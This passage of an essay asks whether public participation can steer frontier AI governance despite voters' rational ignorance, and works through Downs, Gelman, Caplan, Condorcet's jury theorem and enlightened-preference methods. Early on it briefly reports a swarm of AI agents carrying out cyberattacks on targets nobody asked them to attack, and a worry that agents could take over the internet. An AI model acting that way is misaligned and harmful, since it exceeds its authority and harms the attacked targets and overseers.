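# Can Public Participation Steer Frontier AI When Citizens Have Little Reason to Be Informed?

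## The proposal to involve the public and the objection to it

Public participation in AI governance means involving ordinary citizens in decisions about how companies build and release AI systems and how governments restrain them. The decisions with the highest stakes concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies and decisions behind them. Proposals to widen participation range from opinion polls to panels chosen by lottery. Landemore, Sorota and Tang made an early case for the lottery in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). The idea came back in September 2026, after the leaders of the frontier companies began to say publicly that the work was going too fast.

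On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to slow, but not halt, the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. His plan was to place outside evaluators with employee-level access inside every frontier company, have companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and seek coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

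Leaders of three rival companies agreed with Amodei within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Others doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the proposal was a bid to capture the regulators. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but asked who should set the pace, given that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

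Amodei wrote that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. But his three steps are tasks for companies, evaluators and governments rather than the public. On September 23, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed a citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of companies and governments. Landemore and Tang argued that rivals will slow down together only if they trust a witness that none of them controls.

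Other organisations take a similar position. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. DemNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, argues in *AI Governance* that company owners, workers, experts and politicians cannot settle such political questions alone. Even OpenAI, in its June 2026 policy paper *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, wanted the choices made "through democratic processes" and "informed by a robust understanding of frontier capabilities".

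The objection to public participation starts from the conflict between those last two demands. Suppose a government asked every adult whether a company should release its next model. To give a considered answer, a citizen would have to learn what the model can do for someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, how far to trust the tests that measure this, and what competitors at home and in China would do in the meantime. This would take many evenings of reading. Yet the citizen's answer would be one among tens or hundreds of millions, and would almost certainly not change the decision, however wise or foolish it was. If the citizen spent the same evenings choosing a mortgage, the money saved would justify the time.

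So most people, quite sensibly, do not study the matter. Economists call this rational ignorance, which means staying uninformed because learning takes more effort than one person's influence on the outcome justifies. It is not a sign of low intelligence, since a chemistry professor has as little reason as anyone else to read up on AI evaluations before voting. Ignorance would be fairly harmless if people's mistakes cancelled out. But if most people get their ideas about AI from the same films, advertisements and headlines, their mistakes may all lean the same way, and asking more people will not remove them.

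### Who decides at present

The public, whatever its failings, has to be compared with the few people who make AI safety decisions now. In the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, these are mainly company executives and White House officials.

A company's executives judge when a model is ready for release, and since the summer of 2026 the Trump administration has had a say as well. In August it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end confusion over the rules for frontier models, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that it then did not make the rules public. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a de facto licensing system. Two months after the meeting, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or who is allowed to read it. Congress may change this. Hashim,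 Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills in early December, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would in effect write the administration's current practice of pre-release approval into law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers existing state laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

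A second decision is what level of risk is acceptable, and the companies have a great deal of freedom in making it. Landemore and Tang point out that even the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would judge models against risk thresholds that the companies define. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and of people's agency. That view is defensible, and people accept similar trade-offs with cars and medicines, but Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make this decision.

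Another decision is whether to slow development. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow work on a new model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) contrasts this choice with the huge sums of money that discourage slowing down. According to Austin, President Trump threatened the frontier companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI down, then brought their leaders together on September 29 to sign a voluntary accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page accord, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight and leaves the industry to police itself. Three of the six companies are also building a joint body to coordinate testing before release.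 It is modeled on the self-regulator of American stockbrokers but, unlike that organization, has no federal agency overseeing it.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He asked for legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, but still rejected a pause. Citizens are involved indirectly, by electing the president and Congress.

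### Forms of participation

How badly the problem of ignorance bites depends on what a given form of participation asks of a citizen, and the forms differ enormously.

Opinion polls ask the least of participants, who spend a few minutes answering questions that commit nobody to anything. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". This result indicates support for standards but leaves open who would write them, how strict they would be and how much delay people would accept. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) accordingly treats polls only as broad indicators.

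To vote for a candidate or in a referendum, people go to a polling station or send a ballot by post. They are also supposed to learn enough to choose well, but nobody checks whether they have, and a ballot filled in at random counts as much as any other.

In a written consultation, a government or company publishes a plan and invites replies. Citizens have to notice the plan, understand it and write a reply. Few do, and because respondents select themselves, the replies tend to come from people and organisations with strong views or something at stake. Chatbots have made a less demanding version possible. Landemore's August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, mentions that Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries within one week.

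Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies require much more from far fewer people. Both choose participants by lottery, a method called sortition, usually with adjustments so that the group matches the population in traits such as age, sex, region and education. A group chosen this way that learns about an issue, discusses it and reports its views is called a mini-public. Claudia Chwalisz, who runs DemNext, argued in *Citizens' Assemblies*, an episode of the Denizen podcast, that the lottery also changes members' motives, because they have no campaign to finance and no re-election to worry about. The size of the group matters more for the objection from ignorance, because a member of a panel of a hundred has a real chance of swaying the others. The organisers also supply the briefing and set aside time for it.

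A deliberative poll is a mini-public whose members answer the same private questionnaire before and after discussion. Organisers usually also give the questionnaire to a control group of people who did not attend, to separate the effect of the event from the effect of that week's news. The poll measures how opinions changed, and members need not agree on anything. Meta ran a large exercise of this kind in 2022 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment in virtual reality.

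A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days or weekends and agrees on written recommendations. Jenny Stefanotti, the host of Denizen, compares it to jury duty for policy. Ireland has held several, and France held one on climate policy. Citizens' assemblies are the most demanding and the slowest of the five forms, and their slowness is a problem because AI changes from month to month. Landemore therefore proposes using the forms in sequence. A global consultation through chatbots would produce a draft within months, and people would then correct it in online discussions with each other. If there is time, national assemblies and referendums would follow and feed into a global assembly.

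### Four tests of "better"

Supporters believe that wider participation would make AI safety decisions better, and "better" can mean at least four things here. They need different evidence.

One is factual accuracy, or whether participants hold true beliefs about the matters relevant to the decision. Researchers can check this with quiz questions when the answer is known, such as whether a law already requires companies to report incidents. Many of the most important questions about frontier AI have no agreed answer. In September, Amodei worried that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, and researchers had no established answer they could use to mark a citizen who doubted it. A fair test on such questions is whether participants know what the experts disagree about.

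Another test is fit with what people would want if they were informed. How much delay in new medicines to accept for a lower chance of disaster is a question of values, so no expert can mark an answer right or wrong. But a person might still change their answer after learning more. Political scientists try to estimate statistically what people would want if they knew more but were otherwise unchanged, which they call enlightened preferences. An ignorant public can do quite well on this test, because ignorance does harm here only where knowledge would change the answer. For example, someone who has never heard of embedded evaluators may want outsiders to check on AI companies, and may want it just as much after a weekend of briefings. Austin says that the vast majority of people would refuse Altman's bargain, and cites polls to show how strongly Americans favour regulation. The polls support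 that conclusion only if respondents would give the same answers after considering what they would be giving up.

Whether people who did not take part would accept the result is a separate question. A mini-public may change the minds of its hundred members without changing anyone else's. *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for focusing on such temporary gatherings, and argues for studying the enduring publics that shape how people act together. A global assembly on the pace of AI would need outsiders, including rival companies and governments, to trust its result. Landemore concedes that a document based on chatbot consultations with a huge but possibly unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them without throwing them out. That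 may justify starting with an imperfect process, but it does not show whether people today would accept the outcome, which surveys and experiments can test.

The last test is uptake, the degree to which a government or company changes what it does because of public input. A process can do well on the other three tests and fail this one completely. Its members may learn the facts and reach conclusions that most informed people would share, and the wider public may approve, but the government or company may still ignore the report.

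The companies' own experiments came close to this, if Landemore is right about them. She campaigns for assemblies and advised one of the programmes, so she is well informed but hardly neutral. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, gathered principles for an AI model from roughly 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, which gave less biased answers than the standard version in some areas. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, the document that sets out how its model Claude should behave. A small internal team wrote it with advice from a few outside experts and from the model itself. In 2023 OpenAI chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to build prototypes for public input, but Landemore thinks the programme fell far short of what the company's reach could support.

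A binding referendum tends to fail in the opposite way, because the voters may have misunderstood what they were voting on. The law guarantees that the result is adopted, and most of the losing side will usually live with it. OpenAI's choice to slow Astra down was a closed decision. Its staff very probably knew more about Astra's ability to break into computer systems than any panel of citizens could have learned in a few weekends, so the choice may well have been accurate, and it took effect because the company itself made it. But Austin's complaint that nobody elected these people still applies.

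## Why one voter has little reason to study AI policy

The idea of rational ignorance goes back to the economist Anthony Downs. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), he applied to voting the ordinary business rule that something is worth doing only if the return is larger than the cost. Voters mainly give up time to learn about politics, even when the information is free. They gain from choosing the party that would serve them best only if a single vote decides the election.

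Downs made the argument in words. As a formula it is:

value of studying = p × q × B − C

Here p is the pivotal probability, the chance that one person's vote changes the result. The term q is the chance that study switches that vote from the worse candidate to the better one, minus the chance that it does the reverse. B is the benefit of the better outcome, and C is the cost of study. When p is tiny, the return from study is tiny too, unless B is enormous.

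### How small the chance is

To become US president, a candidate needs a majority in the electoral college, where each state has a block of votes. One citizen's vote therefore decides the election only if the other voters in the state split evenly and the state's block is big enough to change the winner. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) multiplies the probabilities of these two events for each state, using forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. It estimates that the average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result, and that voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had a chance of about 1 in 10 million.

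The figure varies widely between elections and states. When Gelman (2016) repeated the calculation for that year's election, voters in New Hampshire and Colorado had a 1 in a million chance of deciding the election, while those in safe states such as Oklahoma had a chance of around 1 in a billion or less. Gelman considers the higher figures fairly solid because counting the realistic results gives a similar estimate. If a candidate could plausibly receive any of 500,000 different vote totals in a state, the chance of an exact tie is roughly 1 in 500,000, and the chance of deciding the election is lower still because the state must also matter nationally. He concedes that the one-in-a-billion figures are speculative. Some readers objected that courts and recounts settle very close elections, but Gelman replied that a single vote can also trigger the recount.

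Suppose an average voter would be $10,000 better off under the candidate with the better AI policy, perhaps because their job would last longer. Studying the candidates' policies takes 16 hours, which the voter values at $25 an hour, or $400 in all. The study has a 10% chance of correcting their vote, and that vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The expected return is $10,000 × 0.1 ÷ 60 million, or less than two thousandths of a cent, so studying leaves the voter almost $400 worse off.

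Downs thought this would hold however much the voter stood to lose from the wrong result, and he was nearly right about self-interested voters. If a voter is certain that the worse candidate's AI policy would kill them, and values their own life at $10 million, the return on study rises but is still less than two cents.

Some people still have good reason to study. Downs listed those who enjoy politics, those who expect an extremely close election, those who want to influence other people's votes, and lobbyists. Lobbyists have especially good reason to study AI policy, because a company may gain or lose billions of dollars from a bill and its staff can talk to the people drafting it. Both its stake and its chance of changing the outcome are far greater than a voter's. Everyone else relies on what Downs called "free" information, which takes no special effort to get, such as conversations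 at work or the radio in the car. Persuaders supply some of this information and pick the facts that suit their cause.

Nearly everybody would benefit from an informed electorate, but each voter has little reason to become informed. In a passage from his 1957 book, reproduced by Cafe Hayek (2017), Downs describes the individual's vote as "lost in a sea of other votes". If the others are well informed, the voter gets good government without studying the issues, and if they are not, one voter's study cannot produce it. Governments solve many problems of this type by compulsion, such as taxing everyone to fund an army, but a democracy can hardly order its citizens to study AI evaluations.

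### Voting for other people's sake

Downs assumes that voters count only personal gains, but many also consider benefits to others. In Gelman's example, someone who voted for Ronald Reagan in 1980 may have wanted a stronger economy and world peace rather than a personal tax cut. Gelman, Aaron Edlin and Noah Kaplan argue that voting can be rational for such people because B then includes the benefit to everyone else.

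The table applies this to a voter who cares about all 330 million people in the United States as much as about themselves. As before, the chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in 60 million, the chance of a correction is 10%, and the cost is $400.

| Benefit the voter counts | Total benefit | Expected return on study | Return minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own benefit of $10,000 | $10,000 | Under 0.002 cents | About −$400 |
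| $100 for each of 330 million people | $33 billion | $55 | −$345 |
| $1,000 for each of 330 million people | $330 billion | $550 | +$150 |

Studying is worthwhile only in the last row of the table. The break-even point is about $727 per person for the average voter, but with Gelman's 2016 probabilities it falls to about $12 in New Hampshire and rises to $12,000 or more in the safest states. Even a perfectly unselfish citizen of a safe state such as Oklahoma would therefore need to think the election enormously important for studying to be worthwhile.

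A larger country does not weaken the altruistic case, because doubling the electorate roughly halves the chance of casting the deciding vote but doubles the number of people who benefit from a better result. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) presents a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that, in an election without an electoral college, this chance cannot be much lower than 1 in the number of voters unless the result is a foregone conclusion. Ord uses the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning, and assumes that the probabilities of the possible vote shares have a single peak.

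This matters for AI because some of the possible losses are catastrophic. If a life is valued at $10 million, $1,000 per person is equivalent to a 1 in 10,000 change in everyone's chance of dying. A voter who cares about strangers has a reason to study if they believe the choice of president changes everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by that much. Many people who worry about AI put the total risk far higher, but the formula uses the difference in risk between the two candidates, which may be small even if the total is large. The voter also has to find out which candidate is safer.

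Critics of altruistic voting have disputed both the benefit and the cost in this calculation. *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2020) criticizes effective altruists, who try to find where their time and money do the most good. It argues that they compare charities using careful research but often just assign subjective values to the difference between two candidates. This is a strong objection in the case of AI, since nobody has measured how much a president changes the risk of a catastrophe. A voter who guesses that the better candidate is worth $1,000 per person will conclude that studying AI policy is worthwhile, but one who guesses $100 will not.

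The $400 estimate may also be much too low. The philosopher Chris Freiman, whose argument Econlib describes, compares voting with the SAT, the American college entrance test. The test takes a few hours, but answering its questions with care requires years of schooling. If learning enough about AI policy took 1,000 hours rather than 16, the cost would be $25,000 and the break-even benefit about $45,000 per person. That probably exaggerates the problem, since so much study would also make a correction more likely and serve the voter in several elections.

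Voters could save time by copying someone who has already studied the issues. Gibbons, in *Political Ignorance is Both Rational and Radical*, accepts that such shortcuts help some people, but finding out which guides are reliable also takes time. This is especially difficult with AI, because many of the best-known guides run or work for AI companies. Freiman and the philosopher Jason Brennan argue that voting to do good is rational only for a small group of unusually knowledgeable people, and Gibbons finds their argument persuasive. On that view, altruism gives some citizens a strong reason to study AI policy but does not produce an informed public.

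### Comfortable beliefs

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks voters reason badly even about the information they have. His book *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) includes a chapter titled *Classical Public Choice and the Failure of Rational Ignorance* and then offers a theory of rational irrationality, in which people indulge comforting false beliefs when doing so does them almost no personal harm.

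In Caplan's account, people tend to keep a false belief when the comfort or friends' approval it brings outweighs the harm they suffer from acting on it. A farmer with a pleasing but false theory about when to plant will lose the crop, so most farmers give the theory up. In an election, the expected harm to the voter is close to zero. Even if a false belief is certain to make the voter in the earlier example choose the wrong candidate, the expected personal loss is $10,000 ÷ 60 million, or about a sixtieth of a cent, which a single cent's worth of comfort would outweigh.

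Free, simple information would help a voter who is merely ignorant, but a voter who enjoys a false belief has a reason to reject the correction. In a 2013 debate in Cato Unbound, the libertarian Cato Institute's online magazine, law professor Ilya Somin compared people who follow politics closely to sports fans. They learn a lot, but they overvalue information that supports their side and talk mostly to people who agree with them. Someone like this could name every frontier model and still misjudge the evidence on AI risk.

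People have reasons to believe what suits them about AI risk. An ordinary voter's mistaken belief about the chance of a catastrophe has almost no effect on that chance, but it does affect how the voter feels and whether acquaintances find them clever or unhinged. It may also fit or clash with the voter's political outlook. Shareholders in Alphabet or Nvidia have a slightly stronger reason to dismiss the danger, because it is unpleasant to think that their savings are growing at the expense of everyone's safety. This motive is weak, but it can still shape what they believe because they also have little incentive to get the answer right.

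Staff at the frontier companies have their salaries and their pride in their work at stake. Suppose an engineer's work adds 0.001 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss to the engineer is $100, which is tiny compared with a frontier company's salary, while the expected loss to the population of the United States is $33 billion. An engineer who thinks mainly of their own interests can treat the danger as zero and feel untroubled. Only a few people, such as company heads and senior politicians, make choices that could noticeably change the risk to themselves, and some of them might knowingly accept that risk for the rewards.

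None of this proves that the comfortable belief is false. A voter has as little to lose by predicting a catastrophe as by dismissing one, and some people enjoy feeling more far-sighted than their neighbours. Caplan's theory therefore doesn't show whether the public worries too much or too little about AI. To find out, researchers have to identify actual mistakes, as Caplan tried to do for economics by comparing the public's answers with economists'. But the theory does weaken the argument that AI safety should be left to the companies because their staff know more, since those staff have more to lose than most voters by changing their minds.

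### Whether voters know how little one vote counts

In *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No*, a reply to Somin in Cato Unbound, the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman rejected the idea that voters' ignorance is rational. He agrees that voters know little and that a single vote almost never decides an election. But the small chance of casting a decisive vote can explain voters' ignorance only if they are aware of it, and he thinks they are not. In one survey, 70% of American voters said their individual votes "really matter". In another, 89% said influencing government policy was a very or somewhat important reason for having voted. Friedman says no more than one or two students in any of his courses had ever heard that a vote might not be decisive.

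People also seem satisfied with what they know. Four months before the 2012 presidential election, 90% of respondents to a Pew poll said they knew what they needed to know about Barack Obama to decide how to vote, and 69% said so about Mitt Romney. Friedman argues that if voters had deliberately left themselves too ignorant to choose, they might as well flip a coin, yet hardly anyone does that on important matters. His explanation is that voters think society is much simpler than it is, so they believe they need very little information. In Cato Unbound's *Rational Ignorance Can't Explain Voter Behavior*, he calls this "radical" ignorance, because people do not know that they have missed anything important.

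Somin suggests that voters sense the odds intuitively rather than calculate them, much as shoppers sense that their choice of television will make a difference. This would explain why most people probably put more effort into choosing their last television than their last president. Voting takes little time, so people may reasonably vote without studying the issues. The comparison gives Somin's view some support but does not settle the matter, because Friedman can reply that shoppers know they are ignorant about televisions, whereas voters think they understand politics.

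Friedman's survey figures are good evidence that voters don't make a conscious calculation, although "really matter" is a vague phrase and some respondents may have meant only that voting is a duty. His other test is less convincing. He points out that the internet has made political information far cheaper, yet ignorance has barely changed in decades, when it should have fallen if cost were the cause. But Downs had already observed that even free information takes time to absorb. If the internet had cut the cost of study from $400 to $4, the voter with a $10,000 stake would still be paying $4 for a return of less than two thousandths of a cent.

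In his 2023 *Synthese* paper, Gibbons tries to reconcile the two accounts. In his view, people are rationally ignorant if they know they could learn more about politics but consistently prefer to do something else, perhaps because politics bores them or makes them anxious. They need no belief about their odds of deciding an election. Someone who changes the subject when colleagues discuss an AI bill, for example, is rationally ignorant of it. People are radically ignorant when the option of learning never occurs to them, as when someone has no idea that outside evaluators can test a model before its release.

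Gibbons adds that people often respond to incentives without noticing. A voter may have stopped paying attention to politics because it never seemed worth the effort, perhaps without ever thinking about why. That person's ignorance is both rational and radical. This answers Friedman's claim that voters must know the odds, but Gibbons's broader definition raises another problem. If a preference for gardening is enough to make ignorance rational, the chance of casting the deciding vote may have little to do with why people are ignorant, and making their votes count for more might not lead them to read anything.

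### What a change of incentives could do

The dispute matters in practice because the two causes of ignorance call for different remedies. People who stay ignorant because learning benefits them too little should learn more when the benefit grows. But a greater benefit may have no effect on people who think they already know enough, since they will not look for facts they do not know they lack.

Paying people to learn can partly overcome this obstacle. A government could pay for good scores on a civics test, and Gibbons notes that the offer would alert people to facts they had never thought of learning. He cites experimental support from the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Markus Prior. Somebody has to choose the facts in advance, though, and could choose them with a political slant. Somin prefers to let people "vote with their feet" by moving to the state or town whose laws they like,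 which gives them a reason to research whatever matters to them. But a person deciding where to live may still overlook something they have never heard of. A remedy for both causes would have to make learning more valuable to people and show them unfamiliar facts. Mini-publics try to do this by giving each member a larger voice and a briefing.

Even a large reward cannot give people knowledge that nobody has. Gibbons compares the problem to offering someone a fortune to play the drums like Tomas Haake of the metal band Meshuggah, which most people would still fail to do. Money might well persuade a citizen to learn what the MONITOR Act would require of a company before it releases a model. It would help much less in predicting whether the Act would prevent a catastrophe or merely move the most dangerous work to another country, and experts face the same difficulty.

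## When individual errors cancel out and when they do not

An electorate in which most people know little can still choose well if their mistakes offset one another. The oldest argument for this is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct, as when a jury decides whether a defendant is guilty. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions: voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they vote independently of one another and of any common influence, and each picks exactly one option. If these hold, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

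Suppose each voter has a 55% chance of being right. In a group of three, all three are right 16.6% of the time (0.55³) and exactly two are right 40.8% of the time (3 × 0.55² × 0.45), so the majority is right about 57% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for larger groups, and for voters who are right only 45% of the time.

| Number of voters | Majority is right, if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority is right, if each voter is right 45% of the time |
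|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

Luck matters less in a large group. If 101 voters each have a 55% chance of being right, the average number of correct votes is five more than half, and luck typically shifts the count by about five. With 1,001 voters, the average is fifty more than half, but luck typically shifts the count by only about sixteen. If each voter's chance is 45% instead, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

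Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, review proofs that a very large group of independent voters gets the right answer if its members are better than a coin toss on average, even if their competence varies. But voters may not meet that condition. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) calculates that, without any information about the voters, the theorem's conclusion is highly unlikely to hold unless better reasoners' votes carry more weight. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, so it does not apply to questions of value.

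### Shared sources and shared mistakes

Voters who watch the same broadcast tend to be right or wrong together, so their errors are not independent. Suppose news coverage is accurate on three questions out of four, and each voter has a 60% chance of being right on those. On the remaining questions, a misleading story cuts that chance to 40%. Each voter is still right 55% of the time overall, but the majority in a group of 101 is right about 74% of the time, rather than the 84% it would reach if voters were independent. In a group of ten million, the majority is right only 75% of the time, because it goes wrong whenever the coverage is misleading.

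*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If any two voters' answers have a correlation of γ, the vote share of n voters varies as much as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. This equivalent number never exceeds 1/γ, however large n is. Although γ is only about 0.03 in the broadcast example, the vote share of ten million voters varies as much as that of about 33 independent voters.

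The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are in basic tension. The broadcast example shows this tension. On the questions with misleading coverage, the votes are independent but the voters do worse than a coin toss. Across all the questions, the voters are competent but their votes are correlated. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the case for an infallible crowd rests on unjustified premises, though larger groups do tend to be more reliable than small ones. That still favours wide participation, but far less strongly than Condorcet's argument does.

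A majority can become less accurate when voters copy one another. Braha and de Aguiar model voters who start with no information and repeatedly copy, or sometimes oppose, the people they meet, along with a few committed leaders who never change their minds. The majority can end up less accurate than if everyone had listened only to the leaders, and accuracy suffers most in networks where a few people have many connections. The simulated voters never exchange reasons, so the result applies to copying, not discussion. It suggests that a public that learned about AI from a handful of famous executives would hold far fewer independent opinions than its size implies.

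### The miracle of aggregation

Some political scientists think democracy can work even if almost everyone guesses. Suppose that 2% of a million voters are informed and all choose the better candidate, while the other 98% vote at random. The guessers split almost evenly, giving about 490,000 votes to each candidate, and the informed voters give the better candidate another 20,000. Luck might shift the guessers' votes by a thousand or so, but the worse candidate would need about 10,000 more than half of them just to tie. The better candidate's win in this situation is known as the miracle of aggregation.

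The miracle disappears if the guessers lean slightly toward the worse candidate. If 52% of them prefer that candidate, he or she receives 509,600 votes and wins. The tipping point is 50 ÷ 98, or just over 51%, if the informed voters all back the better candidate. If they split 60 to 40 in favor of the better candidate, the worse one needs only 50.2% of the guessers.

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan accepts that crowds can be very accurate. When 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, their average was off by one pound, and the studio audience of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire* chose the correct answer 91% of the time. But the people guessing the ox's weight could see it, and nobody had tried to mislead them. Caplan objects that voters' errors about politics are systematic, meaning they lean the same way across many people.

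Somin notes that voters' errors did not cancel out in the American election of 1992, when their average estimates of inflation and unemployment were both about twice the true figures. People may also misjudge policies in the same direction. *Behavioral Public Choice and the Law* (Lucas and Tasić, 2015) cites a poll in which over 60% of American adults supported rules such as stricter fuel economy for cars, but only 29% supported a carbon tax, which many economists consider more efficient. One likely reason is that people can see the cost of a tax more easily than the cost of a regulation. The harm from a rule that delayed AI models would also be hard to see, for example if a medicine arrived later than it otherwise would have.

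Scholars disagree about why people's errors lean in the same direction. Caplan attributes this to rational irrationality, in which people are drawn to comfortable beliefs. *Folk-economic beliefs* traces popular ideas about the economy to mental habits that evolved for life in small groups. Jeffrey Friedman's simpler explanation, in Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), is that most people have never encountered the economists' arguments.

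The miracle of aggregation also requires the informed minority to want what everyone else would want if they were informed. Somin puts this minority at no more than a fifth of American voters and notes that it differs from the rest in income, race, age, religion and ideology. If uninformed votes did cancel out, this unrepresentative group would decide the election.

### Estimating what an informed public would want

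Researchers try to get round this problem by estimating the whole public's enlightened preferences. The usual method has four steps.

1. Researchers ask a large sample of people some factual questions about politics, their opinions on policy, and their age, sex, income, education and so on.
2. They fit a statistical model of how opinions differ between more and less knowledgeable people who are otherwise alike.
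3. They use the model to predict what each respondent would think with a top score on the factual questions and the same background as before.
4. They average these predictions and compare the result with the public's actual opinion.

The invented figures below concern a proposal to license AI models.

| Group | Share of the public | Share of the group that is well informed | Support among its uninformed members | Support among its informed members |
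|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degree | 70% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Degree | 30% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

Actual support is 49%. If everyone were well informed but their backgrounds stayed the same, support would be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 70%, or 63%, which is a majority. A poll of only well-informed people would give 65%, because graduates make up over half of them but only 30% of the public.

Ideally, the method would identify what people would prefer with perfect information, including what they would learn by living through each choice. *The Impact of Information Effects* (Althaus 2003) quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, who described interests in this way. In practice, researchers rely on short quizzes. *Do we live in a 'Post-Truth' era?* (Ahlstrom-Vij 2021) used four questions, which asked who was vice president, Speaker of the House and chief justice, and which party had held the House.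 The justification is that people who know such facts generally know more about other areas of politics. It is much less clear whether they also know more about AI evaluations.

Althaus applied the method to American National Election Studies, including those of 1988 and 1992. He found that low and unequal knowledge significantly distorts measured opinion, and that a fully informed public would be more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others. The distortion arises partly because ill-informed people more often answer "don't know" or answer at random, which gives extra weight to the well informed, who also tend to be richer.

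These shifts are sometimes large enough to change an election. *Why information matters in politics* reports simulations in which informed voters would probably have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones. In another simulation, support for staying in the European Union rose from a minority of British voters to a majority.

### Caplan's test for systematic bias

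Caplan used a related method to test whether the public's mistakes about economics tend in the same direction. His data came from the 1996 Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, for which interviewers telephoned 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists with doctorates. According to *What Makes People Think like Economists?* (Caplan, 2001), interviewers reached the public by random dialling. The economists were chosen at random from American Economic Association members who worked full-time in the field and specialised in domestic policy.

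Both groups answered the same 37 questions. In many of them, respondents rated a possible reason why the economy was not doing better as no reason at all (0), a minor reason (1) or a major reason (2). The table gives some of the average scores.

| Possible reason | Public | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Too much spending on foreign aid | 1.52 | 0.15 |
| Companies sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.47 |
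| Excessive business profits | 1.27 | 0.17 |
| Technology displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.29 |
| Inadequate education and job training | 1.57 | 1.63 |

The groups agreed about education but differed widely on the other four. Caplan inferred four biases from such gaps. In his view, people underestimate the benefits of markets (anti-market bias) and of dealing with foreigners (anti-foreign bias), judge prosperity by jobs rather than production (make-work bias), and think the economy is worse than it is and getting worse (pessimistic bias). Politicians who want to win then have to offer what voters ask for, such as tariffs, even if most voters would be better off without them.

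A gap between experts and the public could also mean that the experts are biased. Economists are richer than most people and have safer jobs, and 95% of those in the survey were men. Caplan therefore estimated what a person with average income, job security, party allegiance and ideology would think if they had a doctorate in economics. Differences in self-interest explained less than 20% of the gap. Adjusting for ideology slightly widened it, because the economists leaned a little further left than the public.

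### Does knowledge explain the gap?

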